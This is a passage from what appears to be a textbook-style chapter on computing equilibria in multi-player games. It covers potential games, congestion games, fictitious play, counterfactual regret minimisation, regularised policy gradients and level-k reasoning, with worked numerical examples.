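Konicki and colleagues compared the new algorithm with an ordinary Nash solver on a bargaining game and a card game. For each solution, they calculated the players' total possible gain from switching strategy in each subgame, and recorded the largest total. This was much larger for the ordinary solver's solutions than for the new algorithm's. Judging by the scales of their graphs, it was roughly 1,000 times as large in the bargaining game and ten times as large in the card game.

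Training against subgame-perfect equilibria also helped the program approach an equilibrium of the full bargaining game faster, even when the goal was an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The advantage was clearest at the two tree-growth settings that worked best overall. Konicki and colleagues suggest that new policies may learn little useful from opponents who rely on empty threats.

Their algorithm looks for subgames only in the tree, so it would have to solve Fox's nine-player coin game all at once, even though the graph splits it into four games of matching pennies and one easy choice.

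## Games in which repeated updates must stop

Koller and Milch use a general solver for each group of mutually dependent decisions, but some groups do not need one. If a game has a potential function, improving one policy at a time always stops eventually, whatever the starting policies and the order of updates. This holds even when the players have different payoffs.

### Potential functions

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, give an example in which three players each choose a route from S to T. The delay on each road depends on how many players use it.

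| Road | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Player A starts on S–X–Y–T, B on S–X–T and C on S–Y–T, so their delays are 9, 5 and 9. C can cut its delay to 8 by switching to S–X–T. A's delay is then 7, and A can cut it to 5 by switching to S–Y–T. B and C now have delays of 6 each, and no player can shorten their delay by switching.

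Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that switching always stops in congestion games like this one. For each road, we add the delay for one user, the delay for two users, and so on up to the current number of users. Summing over all the roads gives 18 at the start, 17 after C's switch and 15 after A's. Each switch lowers the sum by exactly what the switching player saves. If the players join the roads one by one and the switching player joins last, that player adds their own delay to the sum without changing the other contributions. The order of joining does not affect the sum, so the same argument works for every player.

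The sum is different from the players' total delay. The total stayed at 23 after C switched, because C's delay fell by 1 and A's fell by 2, but B's rose by 3.

Monderer and Shapley generalised Rosenthal's idea in 1996. A function P of the profile is an exact potential if, for every player i and every change of strategy from πᵢ to σᵢ,

EUᵢ(σᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = P(σᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − P(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

In the route game, P is minus Rosenthal's sum. For an ordinal potential, the two sides only need to have the same sign. For example, suppose people choose between two political parties, and each wants to be with friends and apart from enemies. In Fabrikant and colleagues' version, a person's payoff is 1 if the friendly feelings outweigh the hostile ones and −1 if the reverse is true. Friendly feelings are positive numbers and hostile feelings are negative. The potential adds up the feelings between every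 two people, reversing the sign if they are in different parties, so keeping enemies apart raises the sum. A switch that raises someone's payoff from −1 to 1 also raises the potential, but by an amount that depends on how strong the feelings are.

Local policy iteration must stop in a game with either kind of potential, provided that we use pure policies and replace a policy only when its owner gains. The proof for a shared payoff also works here, because each replacement raises P. Matching pennies has no potential, because four improvements in a row lead back to the original policies.

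### Reading a potential from the graph

We can sometimes find an exact potential from an influence diagram's arrows. Suppose each player's payoff nodes fall into three groups:

- **Shared:** every player has an identical copy of the node.
- **Own:** no other player's decision has a directed path to the node.
- **Outside:** none of the player's own decisions has a directed path to the node.

Write C for the expected total of the shared nodes, counting one copy of each. Write Oᵢ and Xᵢ for the expected totals of player i's own and outside nodes. Then

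EUᵢ = C + Oᵢ + Xᵢ, and P = C + O₁ + O₂ + … + Oₙ is an exact potential.

To check this, suppose player i changes strategy. The expected value of a payoff node depends only on the tables of its ancestors, so Xᵢ stays the same, and so does Oⱼ for every other player j. Player i's payoff and P therefore change by the same amount, which is the change in C plus the change in Oᵢ.

The paths include information arcs. If Bob sees Alice's move before deciding whether to spend money, a path runs from her decision through his to his cost, so the cost is not one of his own nodes, even though its table depends only on his choice.

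*Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) describes a firm that meets the condition. The players split the firm's value equally, and each pays for their own effort. With two partners, the potential P is half the value minus both costs. Suppose working costs a partner 3 and adds 4 to the firm's value. If both work, each gets 1. The first partner to stop working raises their own payoff to 2, and the other then stops too. A potential guarantees that the updates stop, but they can leave every player worse off. Here the potential rises from −2 to −1 to 0, but both partners end with 0 instead of 1.

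Ui shows that a broader condition is enough. A game in table form has a potential if we can split the payoffs into terms so that each term counts equally for every player whose choice affects it. The potential is the sum of those terms, each counted once. On a graph, every player whose decisions have a path to a term must receive that term, and other players can receive anything. Sandholm (2009) proves in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* that the condition is also necessary for games in table form.

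Whether a game passes the test therefore depends on how the modeller splits the payoffs. If only two players can use the road from S to X, the delay for each user is 2, plus 1 if both use it. A single "delay" node for each player fails the test, because the other player affects it. The game passes if the delay is split into these two parts, because the 2 is an own term and the 1 is a shared term.

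Tree Killer fails even the broader test, because Alice can poison Bob's tree but does not share his loss. A single pass of policy updates, made in order, still solves the game.

### Private information

The same method works when the players have private information, as long as nobody sees anyone else's move. Suppose that in every chance state ω, including whatever signals the players receive, the players' options a have an exact potential v(a, ω). Then the expected potential

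V(π) = Σ over ω: Pr(ω) × v(options chosen in ω, ω)

is an exact potential for the pure policies, and averaging over the players' random choices extends it to mixed ones. When player i changes policy, the other players' options in each state stay the same. In each state, player i's payoff therefore changes by the same amount as v. The probabilities of the states do not depend on anyone's policy, so the averages change by the same amount too. Ui credits these Bayesian potential games to a 1996 paper by van Heumen and colleagues.

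*Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* uses this approach to add private information to Rosenthal's model. Later work applies it to devices choosing between mobile and Wi-Fi networks (*Congestion-Aware Distributed Network Selection for Integrated Cellular and Wi-Fi Networks*, 2017) and to players who may not take part (*Ordinary and Prophet Planning under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games*, 2019).

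Repeated updates can go on forever even if the game in every state has an ordinal potential. Suppose two players play matching pennies while a third, fair coin is tossed that neither player sees. If it lands heads, player 1 gets a bonus of 3 for showing heads, and otherwise player 1 gets the bonus for showing tails. In each state, one face is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so improvements cannot cycle. But the players do not know the state, and each face earns the same bonus on average, so their incentives are the same as in ordinary matching pennies, where improvements do cycle.

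### Two food vans and the weather

Suppose two food vans each choose between a beach and a market. Sun and rain are equally likely. Each owner sees a separate forecast that is right 80% of the time, and the forecasts' errors are independent. A van that has a place to itself earns the following payoffs.

| | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Van 1 at the beach | 10 | 0 |
| Van 2 at the beach | 8 | −2 |
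| Either van at the market | 5 | 5 |

If both vans choose the same place, each loses 4. Each owner's best policy depends on the other's, so the relevance graph has a cycle. The crowding loss is a shared term and the payoffs in the table are own terms, so the potential is the sum of both vans' expected payoffs from the table, minus 4 times the probability that they choose the same place.

Both vans start by always going to the beach, and the owners take turns to update.

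| Update | Van 1's policy | Van 2's policy | Van 1's payoff | Van 2's payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Beach | Beach | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | **Market** | Beach | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | Market | **Follow forecast** | 3 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | **Follow forecast** | Follow forecast | 3.78 | 2.78 | 9.28 |
| 4 | Follow forecast | **Market** | 4.5 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 5 | **Beach** | Market | 5 | 5 | 10 |

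"Follow forecast" means going to the beach after a sunny forecast and to the market after a rainy one. At the third update, for example, if van 1 has had a sunny forecast, the probability that van 2 has also had one is 0.68. The beach is then worth 8 − 0.68 × 4 = 5.28 to van 1, and the market is worth 5 − 0.32 × 4 = 3.72. After a rainy forecast, the beach is worth 0.72 and the market 2.28.

After the fifth update, neither owner can gain from another update. Van 1 has returned to its original policy, but no profile has occurred twice. The second update lowers van 1's payoff by more than it raises van 2's. The potential still rises because it includes the loss from crowding only once, although both vans incur it.

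### What the end point guarantees

Each van owner makes only one decision, so the vans' final profile is a Nash equilibrium.

When a player has several decisions, the updates may stop at a point where the player can't gain by changing any one decision but could gain by changing several together. Updating a player's whole strategy at each step instead guarantees a Nash equilibrium, because the same proof shows that the updates stop, and no player can then gain from any change. If a player has sufficient recall, we can find a best whole strategy by holding everyone else's policies fixed, setting the player's own policies to uniform, and updating that player's decisions in one ordered pass. We keep the new strategy only if it earns the player more than the old one.

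A potential also guarantees an equilibrium in separate policies, which the coin game between Ann and Ben lacked. Any pure profile with the highest potential is a Nash equilibrium, however much the players forget. If a player could gain by changing strategy, they could also gain by changing to some pure strategy, which would raise the potential above its maximum.

### Updating everyone at once

These guarantees apply only when one player changes at a time. For example, two friends want to meet at one of two cafés, and each gets 1 if they choose the same café and 0 otherwise. Their shared payoff is a potential, but if they start at different cafés and both keep switching at once to where the other one was, they never meet. The forgetful player who changed both choices at once got stuck in the same way.

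Smaller steps can prevent the swapping. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, let all players update together but move each policy only part of the way:

new policy = (1 − η) × old policy + η × best reply.

With η = 1/4, the friend who started at the first café goes there with probability 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42. The other friend's probabilities mirror these, so the two probabilities cross and then turn back. If η shrinks slowly towards zero, both settle at 1/2. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the friends meet only half the time. Updating one at a time would have brought them together immediately.

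In games without a potential, whether players who update one at a time ever stop can depend on the order in which they move. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) describes earlier work on games with random payoffs, in which best replies reached an equilibrium when the next player was picked at random but generally did not when players took turns in a fixed order.

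### How long the updates can take

In a game with whole-number payoffs and no chance events, each improvement raises an exact potential by at least 1. The number of improvements is then at most the difference between the highest and lowest potential. Rosenthal's sum in the route game is always between 15 and 33, so the players can make at most 18 improving switches from any start.

When the payoffs are large numbers, the limit on the number of updates can be enormous. Fabrikant and colleagues show that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. PLS is a class of problems that ask for a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. In these problems, it is easy to evaluate any solution and to find a better neighbour if there is one, but reaching a local optimum this way may take a huge number of improvements. Completeness means that a fast method for finding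 pure equilibria of congestion games would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

Their proof uses a game in which each player joins one of two sides. Certain trios of players each have a penalty, which all three members incur if they join the same side. A pure equilibrium is a division in which no single player can reduce their penalties by changing sides, and finding such a division was already known to be PLS-complete. They also show that some congestion games have starting profiles that are exponentially many improvements away from every equilibrium, whatever order the players update in.

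If all players travel between the same two points of a road network, a fast method can minimize Rosenthal's sum. We replace each road with one lane per player, and each lane holds one player. The first lane has the delay the road would have with one user, the second the delay with two, and so on. A standard algorithm then routes everyone so that the sum of the lane delays is as small as possible, and this minimum is also the lowest possible value of Rosenthal's sum. In the three-player example it is 15, the value at which the players stopped switching.

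The problem remains hard when mixed strategies are allowed. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding a Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, is CLS-complete in network congestion games, even if each road's delay is proportional to its number of users. CLS is the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD, and PPAD includes the search for Nash equilibria in general games. The result also applies to a single forgetful player with two options at each decision, for whom finding a profile that is exactly stable decision by decision is CLS-complete even without absent-mindedness.

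Best replies can still converge quickly in a particular game. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) cites a proof by Swenson, Murray and Kar that best replies approach a pure equilibrium at an exponential rate in almost every potential game. This is consistent with the hardness results, because a rate of convergence within each game does not limit how convergence time grows as we add players.

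If a small error is acceptable, we can reject any update that gains the player making it less than some amount ε. Each accepted update then raises an exact potential P by at least ε, so there can be at most (highest P − lowest P)/ε of them. With ε = 0.25, the food vans would stop after the third update, when van 2 could gain only 0.22 by changing. But the resulting profile may be far from any exact equilibrium. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) shows that even with three players, ε may have to be doubly exponentially small to guarantee that the profile is close to an exact equilibrium.

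### Two other reasons for updates to settle

Updates also stop in dominance-solvable games where each player makes one decision. In a dominance-solvable game, we can delete every option that is worse than some other option whatever the other players do, and repeat this with the remaining options until only one profile is left. Local policy iteration finds that profile because a best reply never uses a dominated option. After one cycle nobody uses an option deleted in the first round, after two cycles nobody uses one deleted in the second, and so on. For example, matching pennies becomes dominance-solvable if player 1 gets a bonus of 3 for heads and both players know it. Player 1 shows heads, so player 2 shows tails.

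In a supermodular game, each player's options run from low to high, and a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. For example, shops on the same street may gain more from opening late if their neighbours do too. Suppose every shop starts with its earliest closing time and always picks the earliest of its best replies. Closing times can then only get later, so they must eventually settle, and they do so at the equilibrium with the earliest closing times. Similarly, starting from the latest times leads to the equilibrium with the latest closing times. Both results hold even if all the shops update at once. From other starts, simultaneous updates can fail to settle, as with the friends at the cafés, whose game is also supermodular.

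### Games that move between states

In a Markov game, the players act in one state after another, and their choices can affect which state comes next. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a game may have no potential even if every state has one on its own. In its example, player A receives 2 in every round spent in state 0, and player B receives 2 in every round spent in state 1. The rewards in a state do not depend on the players' choices there, so a constant is a potential for each state. But each player chooses 0 or 1 in every round, and the state changes if their choices differ. In state 0, A therefore wants the choices to match and B wants them to differ, which is matching pennies again.

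The graph condition detects the problem because both players' decisions have paths through the next state to A's later rewards, which B does not share. Leonardos and colleagues prove that potentials in the separate states do combine into one for the whole game if the players' choices do not affect the next state. The potentials also combine if all players always receive the same reward.

When a Markov game has an exact potential, all the players can improve their policies at the same time, each taking a small step in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest. Since a player's payoff and the potential change by the same amount, this is also the direction that raises the potential fastest for that player's policy. The players' steps together therefore raise the potential. Leonardos and colleagues prove that this process reaches a profile in which nobody can gain more than ε within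 a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If the players have to estimate the directions from sampled play, the number is proportional to 1/ε⁶.

Those players can see the current state, but Jordan and Kamgarpour study players who see only noisy signals of their own part of it and do not communicate. Each player's actions affect only that player's part of the state, although rewards can depend on everyone's. At each step there must be a potential that tracks changes in both a player's part of the state and their action. The whole game then has a potential too.

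A player's best policy could depend on everything the player has seen, so Jordan and Kamgarpour let each player use only the last m observations and the actions between them. This works if old evidence has less and less effect on beliefs about the current state. Suppose each new observation removes at least a fraction ρ of the difference between two such beliefs. In a game of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an equilibrium of the shortened-memory game is then an approximate equilibrium of the original. No player can gain more than 8H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1) by switching policies, even to one that uses the full history. With ten steps and ρ = 0.9, a memory of five observations keeps this gain below 0.1, where the total payoff is at most 10. With ρ = 0.5, the same memory gives a limit of 50, which is too large to be useful.

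The shortened game has only an approximate potential, whose changes can differ slightly from a player's true gain. Jordan and Kamgarpour's partial steps still work in this game, and the amount of computation does not grow exponentially with the number of players. The proof requires that every observation be possible in every state and that players keep visiting the situations their best replies would lead to. Under these conditions, with high probability, at least one profile along the way is an approximate equilibrium, though not necessarily the last one. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) also studies learning with approximate potentials and applies its methods to congestion games played over time.

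## Games in which updates cycle

In a game without a potential function, improving one policy at a time may never stop. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 wins if the faces match and player 2 wins if they differ, so players who take turns switching to a pure best reply will keep switching forever.

| Update | Who changes | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
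| Start | – | Heads | Heads | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | Player 2 | Heads | Tails | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Player 1 | Tails | Tails | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | Player 2 | Tails | Heads | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | Player 1 | Heads | Heads | 1 | −1 |

The fourth update restores the starting profile, so the next four updates will be the same.

The only equilibrium is for both players to toss fairly, and switching to best replies does not lead the players to it. Expected utility is linear in a single policy, so at least one best reply is always pure. If player 2 shows heads with probability 0.51, player 1's only best reply is to show heads every time. If the probability is exactly 0.5, heads, tails and every mixture give player 1 the same expected utility, so player 1 has no reason to pick the fair toss. But player 2's fair toss is a best reply only if player 1 also tosses fairly.

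### How to recognise a cycle

The clearest sign of a cycle is a profile that changes and later returns. If the updates follow a fixed order and always break ties in the same way, a profile that returns at the same point in the order will keep returning. A program can detect this without storing every profile. It can save one profile, compare each new one with it, and replace the saved profile after 1, 2, 4, 8 updates and so on.

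Payoffs that rise and fall are a weaker sign of a cycle. In a cycle, each player's payoff rises when that player updates, so it must fall at some other point to return to its starting value. But payoffs can also fall without a cycle. One of the food vans lost money when the other updated, and the vans' updates still stopped.

A game can have a pure equilibrium even if its updates cycle. Suppose each player in matching pennies can also refuse to play, which gives both players 0. If both refuse, neither can gain by putting down a coin, so this is an equilibrium. But once both have put down coins, the losing player gets 1 by turning the coin over and only 0 by refusing, so the updates cycle through the four profiles in which both play and never reach the equilibrium.

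### Replying to average past play

In fictitious play, each player replies to the opponent's average past play instead of the opponent's latest policy. George Brown proposed the method around 1950. After round t, the average changes by the rule

new average = t/(t + 1) × old average + 1/(t + 1) × latest choice.

This is like the partial steps that Jordan and Kamgarpour use, with a step size that shrinks every round. In the table, player 1 starts with heads and player 2 replies within the same round. If a player's options tie, they repeat their last choice.

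| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's share of heads so far | Player 2's share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Tails | Tails | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Tails | Heads | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 6 | Heads | Heads | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The choices never settle. Player 1 shows heads for 1 round, tails for 4, heads for 8, tails for 12 and then heads for 16. But each run changes player 1's overall share of heads less than the one before, and the share slowly approaches 1/2. At the ends of the last four of these runs, it is 0.20, 0.69, 0.36 and 0.61.

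Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that if both players repeatedly best-respond to each other's past play, their average strategies approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. At any point, these averages give lower and upper bounds on the game's value, which is player 1's expected payoff at equilibrium. In one run of matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, player 1 has shown heads 9 times and player 2 13 times after 25 rounds. By mixing in the same proportions from then on, player 1 could guarantee at least −0.28 and player 2 could hold player 1 to at most 0.04, a range that contains the true value of 0.

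Robinson's proof shows that the two limits meet. It divides the rounds into long blocks and tracks a gap, defined as the distance between the limits multiplied by the number of rounds. If every option is a best reply at some point in a block, no option can be far behind by the end, which keeps the gap small. If some option is never a best reply during the block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the result already holds by induction. In both cases the gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the distance between the limits shrinks to zero, though this can take a very large number of rounds.

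Fictitious play also converges in many potential games, although the order of updates matters. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's players updated in turn, while most later work has them update at the same time. When players take turns and one switches options, the new option always does at least as well as the old one against the opponent's latest choice. If no payoffs tie, each switch is therefore an improvement, and improvements cannot cycle in a game with an ordinal potential. Berger uses this to prove that play reaches a pure equilibrium in any two-player game with an ordinal potential and no ties.

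The argument fails if the players update at the same time, because each may be replying to a choice that the other is abandoning. Monderer and Shapley proved that the players' average choices still converge if the game has an exact potential, but this may not help the players. The two friends can keep swapping cafés forever and never meet, even though their averages approach an equilibrium in which each spends half the time at each café.

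### Shapley's example

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail in a game with only three options per player. In the usual version, each player chooses A, B or C. Player 1 gets 1 for choosing the same option as player 2. Player 2 gets 1 for choosing B against A, C against B or A against C. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option with probability 1/3.

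Suppose player 1 starts with A and player 2 replies within the same round. Player 1 then chooses B for 4 rounds, C for 12, A for 29, B for 66 and C for 145. Each run is more than twice as long as the last, so it is longer than all the earlier runs combined. In matching pennies, each run was only four rounds longer than the last, so later runs had less effect on the averages. Here, the latest option makes up 80% of player 1's choices so far at the end of the run of 4, and 61% at the end of the run of 145. This share levels off at about 60% instead of falling to 1/3, so the averages keep circling the equilibrium without getting close to it.

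The players are better off cycling than playing the equilibrium. In every round exactly one of them gets 1, while in equilibrium their payoffs add up to 2/3 on average.

If the averages in fictitious play converge, their limit must be a Nash equilibrium, as Berger notes. Players would eventually stop choosing an option that was not a best reply to the limit, so its share would fall to zero. A run that converges therefore finds an equilibrium, even in a game where convergence is not guaranteed.

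### Minimising regret in each context

Fictitious play computes a best reply over each player's whole strategy in every round. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, instead updates each context separately, as local policy iteration does.

It uses a different weight for each option. In local policy iteration, the weight w(d, pa) includes the probability that the player's own earlier policies lead to the context. The counterfactual value v(d, pa) leaves out that probability, as if the player had chosen every earlier move needed to reach the context, but it still includes the probabilities of chance events and of the other players' moves.

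The stop-or-go game shows why this helps. If the player's policies are to stop and, after going, to pick 0, both weights at the second choice are zero, so local policy iteration is stuck. But the counterfactual values there are 0 and 2, so the second policy changes to picking 2 in the next round. From the fifth round on, the player always goes.

The regret for an option is how much more it would have earned than the policy in use, added up over all the rounds so far:

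Rᵀ(d, pa) = Σ over rounds t = 1 to T: [vᵗ(d, pa) − Σ over options d′: πᵗ(d′ | pa) × vᵗ(d′, pa)].

In the next round, the player chooses each option with a probability proportional to its regret and ignores any option whose regret is negative. If the regrets are 3, 1 and −2, the probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no regret is positive, the player chooses each option with equal probability.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole strategy is no more than the sum of the positive regrets in the separate contexts. After T rounds, this gives

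average regret ≤ Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, |I| is the number of contexts and |A| is the largest number of options in any of them. For matching pennies the limit is 2.83/√T, so 80,000 rounds are enough to bring the average regret down to 0.01. Reducing the limit to a tenth of its size takes 100 times as many rounds.

Low regret leads to an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose player 1 has won u per round on average. By the definition of regret, the most player 1 could earn against player 2's average strategy is u + R₁/T, and the most player 2 could earn against player 1's average strategy is −u + R₂/T. These add up to (R₁ + R₂)/T. The players' payoffs from the two average strategies add up to zero, so (R₁ + R₂)/T is the total the players could gain by switching. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient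 Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, call this connection a folklore result.

Each condition matters:

- **Zero sum:** if the payoffs do not add up to zero, u does not cancel.
- **Two players:** with three, the other two may have moved in step. Suppose they both showed heads in half the rounds and both showed tails in the rest. Their separate averages are fair coins, which would match only half the time, so a good reply to what they did can be a bad reply to their averages.
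- **Perfect recall:** the player needs it for separate improvements to add up to a good whole strategy. In matching pennies with a forgetful player, there is no equilibrium in separate policies to approach.

The average should also weight each round's policy in a context by how likely the player's own earlier moves made that context in that round. Suppose the player in the stop-or-go game stops in one round but would have picked 0 after going, and in the next round goes and picks 2. Over the two rounds, the player goes half the time and always picks 2 after going. An unweighted average of the policies for the second move would instead have the player pick 0 half the time after going.

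Counterfactual values can still be zero in a context that the other players never bring about, which leaves the method no basis for choosing a policy there. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, address this by giving each player explicit beliefs about how they reached each context. Their version measures regret given those beliefs, and keeps the beliefs and policies consistent as it updates them. They prove that it works for two-player zero-sum games. For other two-player games they rely on experiments, in which it performed well on two kinds of game.

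### What happens with three players

With more than two players, neither fictitious play nor regret minimisation is guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium. Regret minimisation does approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution over plans in which no player would gain by choosing a fixed plan before the draw instead of following the plan drawn for them.

*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) compares the methods on a small poker game in which three players get one card each and bet in a single round. An exact method solved the game in 1.1 seconds with a four-card deck but found no solution in eight hours with a five-card deck.

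In the five-card game, regret minimisation did very well for several hundred rounds and then got much worse. Fictitious play improved quickly but kept oscillating. Ganzfried also tested a third method, which minimises the sum of what each player could gain by switching strategy. This sum is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. At each step, the method finds every player's best reply, then moves all the strategies a little in the direction that lowers the sum. A player's strategy can therefore change to reduce what the other players could gain by switching, which never happens in local policy iteration.

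The third method improved steadily, and after 20,000 steps no player could gain more than 0.0016 by changing strategy. But with six cards, both older methods did better throughout. The best results came from running fictitious play for 1,000 rounds and then starting the third method from the best profile found, which brought the largest possible gain below 0.0001. These results cover only one family of games. The sum can have low points that are not equilibria, so the third method isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium either.

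### Making the current policy settle

Fictitious play and regret minimisation produce an average policy for each player, while the current policies may keep cycling. Averaging is inconvenient when neural networks store the policies, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour. Programs have had to keep copies of old networks or train another network to imitate the average.

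A different remedy is to regularise the game by adding a small penalty for policies that are far from random. In matching pennies, let x and y be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. Player 1's expected payoff is 4xy and player 2's is −4xy. If both players repeatedly change their probabilities by 0.1 times the slope of their own payoff, then

x becomes x + 0.4y, and y becomes y − 0.4x.

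Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1.16, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium. Now subtract x²/2 from player 1's payoff and y²/2 from player 2's. The rule changes to

x becomes 0.9x + 0.4y, and y becomes 0.9y − 0.4x.

Each step now multiplies x² + y² by 0.81 + 0.16 = 0.97, and the current policies spiral in to the fair toss.

The penalty usually moves the equilibrium. If a player chooses between options worth 1 and 0, a penalty of 2x² means the player does best by picking the better option only 75% of the time. A smaller penalty distorts the game less but requires smaller steps. In matching pennies, a penalty one-tenth the size of the first one would need a step size below about 0.0125 instead of 0.1. The usual approach is to start with a large penalty and gradually reduce it.

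Liu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for policy-gradient methods, which reinforcement learning uses to improve a policy in small steps from sampled play. In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, at least one of the profiles their method produces is close to an equilibrium of the regularised game. This guarantee, called best-iterate convergence, is weaker than one about the last profile because it doesn't identify which profile is close to equilibrium.

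Earlier regularised methods had guarantees for the last profile, but they relied on counterfactual values, which are hard to estimate from samples. Counterfactual values leave out the player's own chance of reaching a context, so an estimate from sampled play has to divide by that chance, and the result can be very large when the chance is small. Liu and colleagues include the chance, which gives the same kind of weight that local policy iteration uses.

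That brings back the problem of contexts with zero weight, so the method gives every option a minimum probability. It also changes policies more slowly at earlier decisions than at later ones, so the later policies have time to adapt. The method can greatly reduce computation. In the board game Stratego, one standard way of avoiding the division would have to visit more than 10²⁰⁰ information sets in every round, while a single sampled play visits at most 4,000.

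### Private information that persists

In some games, the state changes but the players' private information stays the same throughout. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer DAG-Structured Stochastic Games with Persistent Imperfect Information* (Ganzfried, 2020) applies a combination of fictitious play and policy iteration to a naval game of this kind.

One blue ship tries to sail freely and three red ships try to stop it. Each ship is either weak or strong, and only its own player knows which. In each round the players choose among 7 to 10 actions, and then blue wins, red wins or the confrontation continues. A win is worth 100 and a loss −100. Every action also adds to a running total of hostility. If the total reaches a threshold, fighting breaks out and every player gets −200.

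The current total of hostility is the state, and it can only rise. The algorithm uses this to work through the states in order:

1. Guess what each state is worth to each player.
2. Start at zero hostility, where each ship is equally likely to be weak or strong.
3. Solve the current state by fictitious play, using the guesses for the states that could follow.
4. Use Bayes' rule to work out what the players' actions reveal about their strength, and carry these beliefs forward to the later states.
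5. When every state has a policy, calculate what each state is worth under the new policies, and repeat from step 2.

Step 5 is the evaluation stage of Howard's policy iteration. The order of the states matters because policies in earlier states affect the players' beliefs in later ones. Solving all the states at once would be faster, but each solution would rely on beliefs from the previous round's policies.

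Ganzfried tested two versions with a hostility threshold of 150. In the first, each state had one value per player. After ten repetitions, the most that any player could gain by switching strategy was 5.472. The second kept separate values for each combination of weak and strong ships, which reduced the maximum gain to 0.903. These gains are about 5% and 1% of the smallest payoff in the game, which has a magnitude of 100.

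The figures are estimates, because finding a player's best reply is hard when the other players have private information that persists. The calculation ignored changes of state with a probability below 0.01. In one case, the supposed best reply for a weak ship earns −2.035, less than the −1.916 the ship gets without switching, which would be impossible for a true best reply. Ganzfried later acknowledged in *Best Response Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Stochastic Games* that the rule for stopping the calculation was also unsound. Computing an exact best reply for one type of one player took 26.55 hours, even with the threshold lowered to 100.

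Neither the inner loop of fictitious play nor the outer loop of policy iteration is certain to converge. In an earlier version of the naval game without secrets, the combination converged every time, but it never did when the outer loop updated each state's value only from its neighbours' old values. In 2009, Ganzfried and Sandholm had developed algorithms for games that move between states and proved that if these converge, they converge to an equilibrium. Neither this result nor the similar one for fictitious play guarantees convergence.

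### Limiting how deeply players model each other

Replies in matching pennies cycle because each player reasons about the other without end. We can break the cycle by fixing the number of steps in this reasoning. A level-0 player assumes the opponent moves at random, a level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0, and so on.

Each level then depends only on the one below, so the dependence has no cycle and we can solve the levels in order from the bottom. This gives a definite result, but it need not be an equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose player 2 at level 0 breaks the tie by choosing heads. Player 1 chooses heads at level 1, player 2 chooses tails at level 2, player 1 chooses tails at level 3, and player 2 chooses heads again at level 4. The levels repeat the same cycle as the updates, so the result depends on the chosen depth. If player 1's best reply at some level is the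 same as it was two levels earlier, that policy and player 2's policy at the level in between are best replies to each other, so they form an equilibrium.

Søndberg-Jeppesen and Jensen, in *An Influence Diagram framework for acting under influence by agents*, use this approach to build programs that play against people. People rarely play an equilibrium, and a program can exploit that, so they do not aim for one. For each level, they replace the opponent's decisions with chance nodes that follow the policies from the level below. This leaves a diagram with one decision maker, which they solve by single policy updating with limited memory.

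The test game has two players who push the same piece around a grid, each with a secret preference for where it should go. On a 3 × 3 board, letting the program remember only one move allowed it to plan 32 moves ahead, instead of four, before the computer ran out of memory. But the program played worse when it remembered less. Planning three moves ahead with full memory, it beat an opponent one level below it by an average of 7.32 points. When it remembered only the last two moves, its average margin over 100 games was 0.25 points, too close to zero to count as a win.

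The approach also depends on judging the opponent's level correctly. In a third experiment, programs won on average whenever they did so, but lost in six out of ten pairings when they overestimated it. A program at level 5 lost by 6.21 points to one at level 2, so deeper reasoning can do worse than shallow reasoning if it assumes the wrong level for the opponent.

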